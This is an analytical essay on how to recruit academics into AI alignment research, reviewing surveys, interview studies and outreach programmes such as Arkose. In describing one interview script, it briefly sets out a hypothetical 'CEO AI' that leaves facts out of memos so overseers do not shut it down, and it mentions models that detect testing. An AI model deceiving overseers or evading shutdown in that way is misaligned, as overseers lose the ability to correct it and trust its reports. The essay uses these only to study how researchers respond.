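A commenter with figures from MATS also disputes Wentworth's account of where recruits come from. Only about 20 per cent of participants in its last four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. In the latest round, most applicants came through personal recommendations, followed by posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, with student groups sixth. These figures make it unlikely that undergraduate clubs explain what MATS participants choose to work on. The clubs may still matter, though, because someone who applied after a friend's recommendation may have first heard about AI safety in a club.

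### Geniuses from other fields

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky doubts that someone like Terence Tao, who is used to quick feedback, could tell good alignment work from bad. He adds that people already famous for their brilliance chose fields where it would show, even though humanity may have needed them more elsewhere. He also argues that alignment requires some rare ability that any given person, however brilliant, probably lacks.

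A Fields Medal is little evidence of how someone will handle a question whose answers nobody knows how to grade. That ability is equally rare among unknown recruits, so its rarity isn't a reason to prefer them. The choice of field matters more for recruitment, because a mathematician who has spent her career on problems that show her talent may look for another one.

Yudkowsky goes further. He noticed the danger without being persuaded, and he doubts that people who needed a persuasive argument will do real alignment work. If he is right, both letters are nearly pointless, because a professor who needs either one is unlikely to do that work. But he admits that he doesn't understand the ability to notice the danger unprompted or know how to teach it, and his main example of someone who has it is himself. Fermi is a counterexample from another field. He at first dismissed Szilard's worry about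 a chain reaction, but within four years he had led the construction of the first nuclear reactor. However, he had an established theory to work with, which Yudkowsky would say alignment lacks.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for very talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their twenties. He writes that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead and made real progress. So he thinks physics attracts the right sort of talent, but he would rather reach people before they settle into a field.

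If there is money to spend, Yudkowsky has a little more hope in promising to pay large rewards for good work once it is done, because funders wouldn't have to guess who will succeed. Someone would still have to recognise the good work, though, and he thinks funders can't do this without his close supervision. He expects a billion dollars spent on the field to produce mostly noise, which would drown out what little progress there was.

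*AI safety undervalues founders* takes the opposite view of growth, arguing that more researchers would achieve more in total even if their average quality fell, and that the field can protect itself by setting high standards for grants and advanced training. The two positions differ mainly over whether anyone can apply those standards. If grantmakers can recognise good work, weak proposals only take up some of their reading time; otherwise, every weak project makes a good one harder to find. The current shortage of grantmakers makes this worry more serious, although that shortage is easier to fix than an inability to recognise good work.

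### Problems that decision-makers can't see

A recruit might even do harm by solving a real safety problem. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are therefore unlikely to release an AI system, or allow others to, until the problem appears to be solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so they may go ahead without a solution.

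Wei Dai thinks that work on highly legible problems, which leaders readily recognise, may have negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. An invented example shows why. Suppose a company will release a powerful system once researchers have solved the problems its leaders recognise. The only problem they recognise will take four years to solve and an unrecognised one will take seven, so the company will release the system three years too early. If new recruits solve the recognised problem in two years, the company will release it five years too early. But if one recruit convinces the leaders that the unrecognised problem is real, they will wait seven years.

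Wei Dai had repeatedly said he wanted more philosophers in the field, yet he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. The idea came to him when he tried to understand why. He realised that he really wanted more people to work on illegible problems, and Anthropic might put Carlsmith on legible ones. A commenter on his follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, thought that alignment work at AI companies is legible almost by definition, except when people try to make obscure problems clear to their colleagues. When someone suggested that Carlsmith could do this, Wei Dai hoped he would.

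This gives recruiters a different reason to want professors, who could be very useful here even without solving anything. Professors are used to turning a vague worry into a definite question, and when they say a problem is serious, officials may listen.

Several readers doubted that leaders would delay a release until legible problems were solved. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies release a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they are right, solving a legible problem does less harm than Wei Dai fears, because it doesn't bring the release forward, but making another problem legible also achieves less. Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to any problems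 that do delay a release.

Wei Dai also discusses Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to align current models, a legible problem, before they can learn how to align much more capable ones. Dai would question exactly how the second problem depends on the first, and how promising the existing approaches to aligning more capable models are. He would also ask Christiano whether some more obscure problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on. Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's whole argument because Dai objects to good work on the grounds that others will respond badly to it. Wentworth worried more that work on legible problems makes the illegible ones worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

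Wei Dai gave no examples of illegible problems in the original post because he expected most readers to dismiss them as unreal. That is consistent with his theory, but someone whose problem didn't matter could give the same reason. One reader suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Neither a professor nor her recruiter has a simple way to tell those problems from important ones that are illegible.

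### Can anyone point to the right problem?

TsviBT returned to the subject in 2026, when a mathematician asked on LessWrong what to tell colleagues who were alarmed about AI. MIRI used to say that alignment was more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem. TsviBT added that it might look like a mathematics problem but is more of a conceptual one, about what minds are and how they work. This would explain why mathematicians could solve the problems MIRI wrote for them without making progress on the central difficulty.

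In TsviBT's experience, telling people about that difficulty hasn't helped either: "it just doesn't seem to work to point people at the problem". TsviBT considers several explanations. People may be unwilling to leave a question open for years while making progress on it. They may be overconfident, or lack the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail. Perhaps nobody is clever enough, or TsviBT is deluded. TsviBT roughly estimates that even three times as much alignment research as the field has done in two decades would come nowhere near a solution. TsviBT would rather recruit mathematicians and scientists to work on increasing human intelligence.

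Wentworth thinks the right people see a way to start on the problem once they understand it, so he and TsviBT give recruiters different advice. TsviBT doesn't say how many people were involved or what their backgrounds were. Wentworth could still be right if few of them had a physicist's training, but if many did, his plan has already failed once on a small scale.

### Tractability and taste

Much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting may be a sensible choice of problem. A critic who reviewed the post a year later argued that researchers are often right to work where they can make progress. Hamming would have agreed, since he didn't consider a problem important unless someone had a way to attack it. By his rule, Carol was right to leave a problem she had no way to attack, at least until she had an idea.

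Theorists also disagree about which problems are central. One commenter observed that their lists all differ, and that Christiano once published 27 points about Yudkowsky's views, many of them disagreements. Most of these theorists must therefore be wrong about something important, and a recruit who loyally sticks to one theorist's hard problem could spend ten years on the wrong one. The commenter thought that such stubbornness had historically done about as much damage as streetlighting (choosing problems because they are easy to work on), and pointed to how little progress many of the leading research programmes of 2018 had made.

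Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, compared Wentworth with the experts on language who insisted that neural networks only imitated understanding. Those experts thought that work on larger networks avoided the real problem, and they turned out to be largely mistaken. Gao added that most work in any field is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that poor work is normal, but that in alignment it is also what spreads. Gao replied that the same had been true of AI research, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed the early paper on how models improve with size.

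They partly agreed on interpretability. Wentworth said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have, so his objection to that work is mainly that it will take too long.

A more sympathetic reviewer found Wentworth's account of flinching insightful, but thought that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, if these are well enough developed. The reviewer preferred to see alignment as a search for deep scientific understanding rather than an attempt to solve one given problem. This view supports writing puzzle letters to professors, who have had decades to develop their taste, although they developed it on other subjects. Yudkowsky's point about quick feedback applies here, because a mathematician's sense of which questions are deep comes partly from seeing which ones led to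 theorems.

### What would settle it

Wentworth suggests judging research by whether it will still matter once people have solved the rest of the problem and many other things have changed, a standard both sides could use. Someone could take a few hundred safety results from several years ago and ask judges from both camps to sort them into easy and hard problems without knowing the researchers' names. A different group would then check which results still hold for much more capable models and which ones later researchers needed. If Wentworth is right, most of the easy results should no longer matter. If his critics are right, later work should depend on many of the easy results, and the ambitious programmes should have stalled.

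To be informative about recruitment, the study would also need data on who produced each result and how they entered the field. It could then compare physicists with other recruits, and professors with students. Nobody appears to have done this. The MATS figures cover who enters one programme, and the remark about 2018's research programmes is one commenter's impression.

Even a careful study might not persuade Soares. He expects the decisive failure to come when AI systems suddenly become far more capable, and a method could work on every model before then and still fail.

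## How researchers react to each framing

Advocates of the interesting-problem framing expect researchers to be more receptive to a technical opening than to a warning. The evidence mostly supports them, but almost none of it comes from comparisons in which only the opening differs. The evidence also concerns the early stages of recruitment, when people listen to an argument, like it or come to believe it.

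### A doctoral student's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics while he was a master's student and then a doctoral student in Tübingen. That total, given in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), includes short chats as well as long conversations, talks and group meetings. He and a colleague also presented an introductory poster at two gatherings of machine learning doctoral students. Most of the academics he spoke to were doctoral students, and only a handful were professors.

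The academics Hobbhahn spoke to were more open to AI safety than he had expected, especially if he began with a technical difficulty. He might say that nobody can see why a neural network gives the answers it does, or that a powerful system could become uncontrollable. When he began with existential risk, they were less likely to take him seriously. Some seemed to think he wanted attention, or was using a tiny chance of an enormous disaster to pressure them. He sympathised, because he would also doubt someone who told him that overuse of fertiliser would end civilisation but couldn't explain how. He found it easier not to mention extinction unless somebody asked.

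In one of his technical openings, Hobbhahn asked people to consider how good GPT-3 was (it was then OpenAI's best-known language model), imagine a similar system ten years later, and think about what could go wrong if nobody understood it or could control it. This simple version was often enough to convince people that somebody should work on the problem. It is an argument about consequences and gives the listener nothing to solve, and none of his technical openings were puzzles like the one in the complexity theorist's first letter. His experience is therefore better evidence for starting with a danger people can picture than for leaving the stakes out, and a letter about importance could also start with such a danger.

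People found it easiest to picture deliberate harms, such as a government using AI for surveillance. Many had a strong intuition that AI is just a tool and will do what its users want. After some discussion, they usually agreed that accidents were less far-fetched than they had first thought.

An academic who replied to the post had discussed AI safety with about 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, mostly in the behavioural and biological sciences. No single opening had worked for all of them. Colleagues on the political left often responded better to concerns about unemployment and biased algorithms, and libertarians to concerns about censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were surprisingly receptive to arguments about extinction, perhaps because they tend to think of civilisation as fragile. This is one person's impression, but it comes from far more conversations with faculty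 than Hobbhahn had. If it is right, a recruiter who knows only that academics on average dislike talk of extinction could send a particular professor the wrong letter.

### Why the professors were dismissive

In Hobbhahn's conversations, postdocs and professors dismissed the subject most often, although some professors were intrigued. Hobbhahn warns that a handful of conversations is not strong evidence, but suggests three explanations. Senior people owe their status to their current field, so they have a motive to stay in it. They were also much more experienced than the student talking to them. And in their years of working with machine learning, they had repeatedly seen AI fall short of its promoters' promises.

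A recruiter would respond differently to each of these explanations. If professors were protecting their status, a better letter wouldn't help much, but a grant or a respected journal might. If they discounted the message because it came from someone junior, they could give it fairer consideration coming from a well-known colleague. If they were remembering earlier disappointments, AI's progress since 2022 should already have changed some of their minds.

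Many of the people Hobbhahn spoke to asked how they could contribute. He usually suggested a path from their own research, such as reward design for someone who worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. But they were often more interested in describing their existing topic as AI safety than in changing it. Hobbhahn admits that he once did the same, and he recommends pointing it out politely. A technical opening makes this relabeling easy. If a recruiter describes safety as making models robust, a professor who already studies robustness can agree and continue her work unchanged. She would need to know which failures the recruiter is worried about to judge whether her work is relevant to them.

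Hobbhahn changed more than his opening over the years. He stopped trying to convince people and explained why some researchers were worried, which made the conversations feel more collaborative. He also sent papers instead of blog posts, because doctoral students and postdocs took papers more seriously, even those no journal had reviewed. Meanwhile, he became more senior and AI systems improved. He thought the conversations had become much easier over about three years, but he couldn't tell how much each change had contributed.

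He reviewed the post about a year later. By then he was talking less to academics and more to lawmakers, journalists and people in civil society, who were much more receptive to hearing about the stakes. He had found that building something smarter than us without knowing how to control it is "quite intuitively scary". But this was a different audience, and ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022. He guessed that fewer than one in ten of these people went on to do something about it.

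### Eight readings, rated by 28 researchers

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns contacted randomly selected researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences, in 2021. About 28 researchers went through eight introductions to AI safety, some of them recorded talks with transcripts. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

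Four of the introductions were by prominent AI researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Another was a talk by Gates about 97 interviews with AI researchers. The others were by Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, and by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who were then at Open Philanthropy. The table ranks the introductions on the three ratings combined and shows the order in which the researchers read them.

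| Overall rank | Author | Title | Order read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt | More Is Different for AI | 3rd |
| 2 | Gates | Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI | 7th |
| 3 | Bowman | Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns | 2nd |
| 4 | Schulman | Frequent arguments about alignment | 8th |
| 5 | Russell | Of Myths and Moonshine | 1st |
| 6 | Christiano | Current work in AI Alignment | 6th |
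| 7 | Cotra | Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning | 5th |
| 8 | Carlsmith | Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI | 4th |

In written comments, the researchers repeatedly said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers, and they asked for realism and empirical evidence. Gates and Burns concluded that the introductions most popular among effective altruists may not work well on machine learning researchers. They called for more short technical primers and more collections of problems that such researchers could start on immediately.

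The exact order of the readings is uncertain. On the question about liking, Steinhardt's mean score was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader calculated that if the two were equally popular, a gap at least this large would appear about 29 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the ratings as if they came from different people, but the same people rated both, so comparing each person's two scores would have been a more sensitive test. Gates and Burns treated several of the readings as roughly tied.

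### What the ranking can't separate

Carlsmith's talk, which argues directly that AI poses an existential risk, may have come last for reasons other than its important-problem framing, because it also differed from Steinhardt's posts in author, style and most of its content. The researchers could see who had written each piece, so a complaint that an essay is speculative may partly reflect that they didn't know the author. One reader of the study suggested swapping the names, so that a famous machine learning researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted there would be enough time, money and access to researchers to run such a test.

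Another problem is that everyone went through the introductions in the same order. The three lowest-ranked came one after another in the middle. Carlsmith's argument may have put people off and lowered their opinion of the two that followed, or the researchers may have disliked all three regardless of order. Fatigue over the roughly three and a half hours allotted doesn't explain the pattern, because Gates's talk and Schulman's article came last and did fairly well.

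The ranking also doesn't separate the two framings. Christiano's talk, an overview of research directions in alignment, is one of the closest of the eight to a list of technical problems, and it came sixth. Gates's talk came second, although one viewer said it dealt with alignment and existential risk from beginning to end. Bowman's article, which urges colleagues in his field to take safety concerns seriously, came third. The successful introductions are more alike in audience than in framing. They address machine learning researchers in familiar terms, and Gates's talk responds to objections that such researchers had raised.

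Steinhardt's posts barely argue that AI poses an existential risk. Their main point is that machine learning systems can acquire qualitatively new abilities and failures as they grow. He contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems, and he thinks machine learning researchers underrate the philosophical approach. Although the raters complained about philosophy, they gave their highest marks overall to this partial defence of it by someone in their own field.

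A popular introduction also isn't necessarily persuasive. A commenter on Gates's post pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Another reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but might come away from Gates's talk knowing that alignment is a real subfield and what its main arguments are. Neither guess has been tested, because participants in the study weren't asked whether a reading had changed their minds.

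Some readers still defended gentle introductions because a researcher who starts thinking about the topic may come to the worry independently a few months later. Others were uneasy about choosing arguments for their effect. One critic objected to an apparent assumption that the arguments were correct and only the presentation needed work. If experts marked Carlsmith's talk down because they found a flaw in its reasoning, recruiters would do better to find out what the flaw was than to improve the opening paragraph.

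### A randomised test

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to an experiment. Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds were academics, but their median experience was about five years, so few can have been senior professors. Around 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported the survey.

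The survey software randomly assigned each participant a short passage to read. One was from Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, in which an eminent researcher explains the worry about alignment. Another was from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies. A third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The control group read a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention human-level AI or existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

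Participants became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Although they considered Russell's passage the most plausible, Field found no significant differences in how much the passages changed their beliefs. This supports the critics who doubted that the most popular introduction would be the most persuasive.

The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading to the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale. Comparing only the final answers of two such groups would give a standard error of about 0.36 (1.19 × √(2/22)), so their averages would have to differ by roughly 0.7 of a point to be statistically significant. Using each person's earlier answers reduces the noise somewhat, but a passage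 that takes less than five minutes to read would still have to be remarkably persuasive to change a researcher's considered view that much.

None of the passages presented a technical puzzle without mentioning the stakes, so the test doesn't compare the two letters. It is relevant to the worry that alarming researchers will backfire. Some participants complained of dramatic storytelling and naive extrapolation from graphs, but Aschenbrenner's readers didn't become measurably more dismissive than the others. The sample was small enough that a modest backlash could have gone unnoticed.

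### Have they heard the arguments?

Field also asked how familiar participants were with four ideas from AI safety. One-third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, 63 per cent for instrumental convergence and 77 per cent for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

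People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. If so, a letter that clearly explains one central idea might achieve more than one that presents a puzzle or a warning on the assumption that the professor already knows the idea.

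But worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and the safety researchers in the sample were both worried and well read. The correlations were also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

Participants were less divided about whether to take the subject seriously. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks. Assuming nearly everyone answered both questions, at least about a fifth agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100 = 20). A recruiter could reasonably expect them to listen to a measured account of the danger but resist an exaggerated one.

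### An hour on extinction at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a more recent study, examines how people respond when they hear the stakes first and at length. It compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions.

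The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The effect was largest among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described their knowledge of the arguments as expert, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

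The result is encouraging for the important-problem framing, because a blunt case about extinction didn't turn the newcomers against its conclusion. But they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their starting estimate of about 50 per cent was also far above the median of 5 per cent among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. A professor who thinks the danger is negligible might not have come, or might have left early.

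There was no control group either, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may feel they ought to give a higher number. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers who reported the result. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or other academic researchers. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between people inside and outside academia, but the sample included only 25 academics, counting students and staff, so they could have detected only a large difference.

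The contrast between Harvard's newcomers and Field's participants may have more to do with time than with framing. In an hour of live discussion, a speaker can answer a particular listener's objection, which a short passage can't do. People with a general interest in science may also be easier to persuade than people who build AI systems. The results from the ten self-described experts don't settle this, because the question measured their knowledge of arguments about AI risk, not of AI itself, and they may already have heard the arguments.

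### Before and after ChatGPT

Hobbhahn published his post in October 2022, and Gates and Burns released their ratings that December, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Much of what their audiences called speculative is now easier to observe, but both sources may still be relevant because the opinions of published AI researchers changed surprisingly little at first. *2022 ai expert survey results* reports that, before ChatGPT came out, 69 per cent of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, compared with roughly 70 per cent a year later. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was 5 to 10 per cent in 2022 and, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys, 5 per cent on most versions of the question in 2023.

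A larger survey, which a team at University College London ran in the summer of 2024, suggests that extinction was still rarely a researcher's greatest worry about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses, about three-quarters of them from people in universities or research organisations. Participants named, in their own words, what worried them most about AI. About 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment or control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent, followed by other misuse at 10 per cent and misinformation at 9 per cent. The academics Hobbhahn spoke to before ChatGPT's release had also found deliberate harm more plausible than accidents, so that view seems to have persisted.

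O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent figure as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets, and they criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone can think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry most about the misinformation they see every day. The London survey suggests that a recruiter's letter about extinction usually won't open with the professor's main concern, but it doesn't show that she would stop reading.

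The researchers' dislike of speculation may now count less against a letter about the stakes. In 2022, the claim that an AI system might behave differently during a test usually rested on a thought experiment. Evaluators have since found models that can detect when someone is testing them, so a recruiter can begin with a measurement that is both a research problem and a reason for concern. The raters in the pilot also wanted to hear from AI researchers, and a recruiter can now cite the hundreds who signed a statement in May 2023, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

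Mathematicians seem to have gone from disbelief to alarm by 2026. Even the 2024 survey predates that change, and it covered researchers who had published AI papers, so it is a poor guide to how a complexity theorist would react now.

Researchers probably still relabel their existing work as AI safety, because the practice never depended on what they thought of AI. Funders now offer far more money for AI safety than in 2022, so a professor has more to gain by describing her current project as safety research, whichever letter she receives.

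## What researchers do after the conversation

Kestin and Soares surveyed their Harvard audience straight after the event, so they could measure beliefs but not later actions. Vael Gates, who also ran the pilot study of introductory readings, started two programmes that did contact researchers again months later.

### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through their NeurIPS or ICML papers and five through recommendations. The invitation offered payment, resembled one for an ordinary academic survey and didn't mention AI safety. By Gates's recollection, usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference researchers replied, which skewed the sample towards sociable people with time to spare. The sample was also young, with 38 PhD students and 15 professors, ten of whom were assistant professors.

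*Interview with cvgig*, the transcript of a conversation with a computational neuroscientist, shows how the script worked. Gates asked about the neuroscientist's research, then about hopes and worries for AI, and then whether AI would ever be able to do every present-day job. Gates followed with two arguments about risk, both involving an AI system that runs a company.

In the first, the owner tells the "CEO AI" to maximise profit without running out of money, exploiting people or causing side effects. Nobody is good at turning wishes like these into a mathematical objective that a system can optimise. A highly intelligent system may therefore pursue something its designers didn't intend, which would be dangerous.

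The second argument adds a safety rule requiring people to approve the system's big plans on the basis of a one-page memo. The system detects that they shut it down when the memo includes certain facts, so it leaves those facts out because it can't make a profit once it is shut down. It does this even though nobody gave it a desire to survive, because avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. This is an example of instrumental convergence.

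Fifty-five of the 97 accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and 55 accepted the second, though they weren't all the same people. Both arguments are about danger, so the script is much closer to the important-problem framing than to the interesting-problem one.

The neuroscientist "completely" agreed with the first argument, and was already troubled by how little anyone understood what neural networks learn. Gates then asked what would lead them to work on long-term risks. The neuroscientist said they would need either to believe their own work was contributing to the problem or to see strong evidence that very capable systems were close. Otherwise they had their own interests and priorities, and safety was "something to get to eventually". Gates admitted to not working on technical safety either.

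A recruiter could answer part of this more easily now. In 2022 Gates could offer only a published estimate that such systems would arrive around 2060, and AI has since advanced much faster than that date implied. But the neuroscientist would still have other priorities. Gates also had no specific project to suggest, although someone who worries that networks are inscrutable might have liked a problem in interpretability.

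### Five months later

At the end of July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers again, mainly to ask permission to share their transcripts, which the other 11 had already given. The email also asked two yes-or-no questions about the effects of the interview. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51 per cent) said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work.

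Because 95 per cent replied, Gates avoided the usual problem with follow-up surveys, which is hearing mostly from enthusiasts. But the number who acted is small, so random variation alone makes any share from about 9 to 24 per cent plausible among similar researchers.

The answers are harder to interpret. The question about beliefs didn't ask which way they had moved, so a sceptic who became more sceptical could truthfully have said yes. Among people who had accepted the first argument, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, a lower share than among those who had rejected it. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022), a companion to a longer analysis with Maheen Shermohammed, Gates concedes that it is hard to know what "a new action" was. Some people who answered no added comments about projects and decisions, which suggests they had taken the question seriously. For those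 who answered yes, the action could have been a new research project or a conversation with a colleague.

### The people who acted hadn't said they would

During the interviews, Gates asked many of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. None of the 12 who later reported a new action had said they were interested.

| Answer about working on alignment | Replied to the follow-up | Reported a new action |
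|---|---|---|
| Interested, with reservations | 11 | 0 |
| Already working on it | 2 | 0 |
| No | 28 | 7 |
| Not asked, or no clear answer | 41 | 5 |

This could be chance. If the seven actions in the first and third rows had been spread at random among those 39 people, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that none were by the 11 interested researchers. Gates also asked the question selectively, mostly in later interviews and rarely of people who had rejected the arguments.

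But Gates came to think, plausibly, that researchers had heard a narrower question, about whether they were free to take on an alignment project related to their existing research. Someone could honestly say no to that and still raise the subject with a student or change a decision in a current project. Some may also have said "I'd be interested, but" out of politeness to an interviewer who was paying them. Either way, field-builders who report how many academics expressed interest are reporting intentions, and these figures give no reason to expect action.

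Answers to another question better predicted what people would say later. Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes. Those who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months afterwards (a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions). None of the 19 who said no and replied to the follow-up reported a new action. Almost all of the 12 people who did report one had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, so the conversation may have mattered most to people who were new to the idea.

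### Asking for a project close to home

Thirteen of the researchers were interested in alignment but had reservations, and nearly all of them said they would need to learn more or have a more specific research question or some incentive. People who weren't interested mostly said they had other priorities and skills, or that the problem wasn't theirs to solve. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first. Gates concluded that anyone presenting the risks should bring concrete problems related to the listener's current work, so that a researcher can add an alignment project without completely upending that work.

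This is good evidence that fit matters, and it counts somewhat against both of the complexity theorist's letters if they go to people in other fields. But it only shows what researchers said they wanted, and the people who asked for a specific question were largely the same people who then did nothing. Gates sent interviewees reading material afterwards but doesn't describe giving them projects matched to their skills, so the lack of a suitable project may have been a real obstacle that nobody removed. Alternatively, asking for a better-defined problem may have been a polite way to decline. Giving a suitable project to a randomly chosen half of them would have shown which explanation was right.

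The interviewer may matter too. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) compares the interviews with therapy, where the relationship affects whether people open up. Gates thinks it helped to be friendly, well informed and a postdoc at Stanford. Gates also expects people with established careers to change their minds more slowly than students, because they have a more detailed view of the world and need more dialogue to fit a new idea into it.

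### Are eminent researchers more receptive?

Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities. The correlation with university rank was −0.37 among 67 people, negative because the best university has rank 1. Those who accepted both also had a higher average h-index (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). Field-builders would like this to be true, since it suggests that the academics they most want are the easiest to convince.

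However, the analysis tested many relationships. Judging by its row numbers, one table comparing researchers' characteristics with their answers contained more than 360 correlations. If none of them were real, about 18 would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance (360 × 0.05), and 17 did. The result for university rank has a p-value of 0.002, but 360 unrelated comparisons would produce about 0.7 results with a p-value that low on average. Gates notes that the figures are not corrected for multiple comparisons. The correlations are a reasonable source of hypotheses for another study to test.

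Recruiters may gain little even if eminent researchers do find the arguments more convincing. Researchers with a high h-index were no more interested than the rest in working on alignment, and accepting the arguments did not reliably predict who would report an effect months later.

### Three hundred and eleven calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that held one-to-one calls with machine learning professionals, including professors, postdocs, PhD graduates and engineers. It gave researchers much of what the interviewees had asked for. A caller introduced the risks, discussed research directions related to the person's expertise, and pointed out relevant jobs and grants. Arkose could also introduce the person to one of 41 safety experts. It held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, and spoke to 96 per cent of them only once. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average.

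Most of the calls came from cold emails to people with papers at the leading machine learning conferences. Arkose wrote to between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3 per cent responded. The rate had fallen from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent after Victoria Brook replaced Gates as director. Arkose thought this was partly because it had already written to the most promising people, and partly because Brook worked in Britain, which left fewer convenient hours for Americans. Arkose judged that 46 per cent of those who came through cold email had no previous knowledge of AI safety.

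Arkose reported in its closing statement that 78 per cent of participants said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That figure covers only the 52 per cent who filled in a form immediately after the call, so about 126 of the 311 people are known to have said this (311 × 0.52 × 0.78).

"Accelerated" usually meant something modest. Arkose gave a breakdown of the first 86 forms:

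- 61.6 per cent expected the call to bring their involvement forward by up to 3 months;
- 13.9 per cent expected 3 to 12 months;
- 3.5 per cent, or three people, expected a significant change of trajectory.

These were predictions, because the form asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement. They are also hard to interpret for someone who had never heard of AI safety. Starting three months sooner is a small gain if she would have taken it up anyway, and "three months" doesn't describe the call's effect if she otherwise never would have. By the time Arkose had made 223 calls and collected 115 forms, the number of people expecting a significant change was still three.

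Arkose also sent a form six months after the call, and had received 12 replies by the time it had held 223 calls. Five of those people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Three out of 12 would be a remarkable rate if it held for everyone, but people with something to report were probably the most likely to reply. Nearly everyone replied to Gates's follow-up, but its question was vaguer. A survey with Arkose's questions and Gates's response rate would have been much more informative than either.

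The calls ease one doubt about the interviews, that the results depended on Gates personally. Among people who gave feedback, 79 per cent reported an acceleration after a call with Gates and 76 per cent after a call with Brook, though only 38 of the forms concerned Brook.

### What each effect cost

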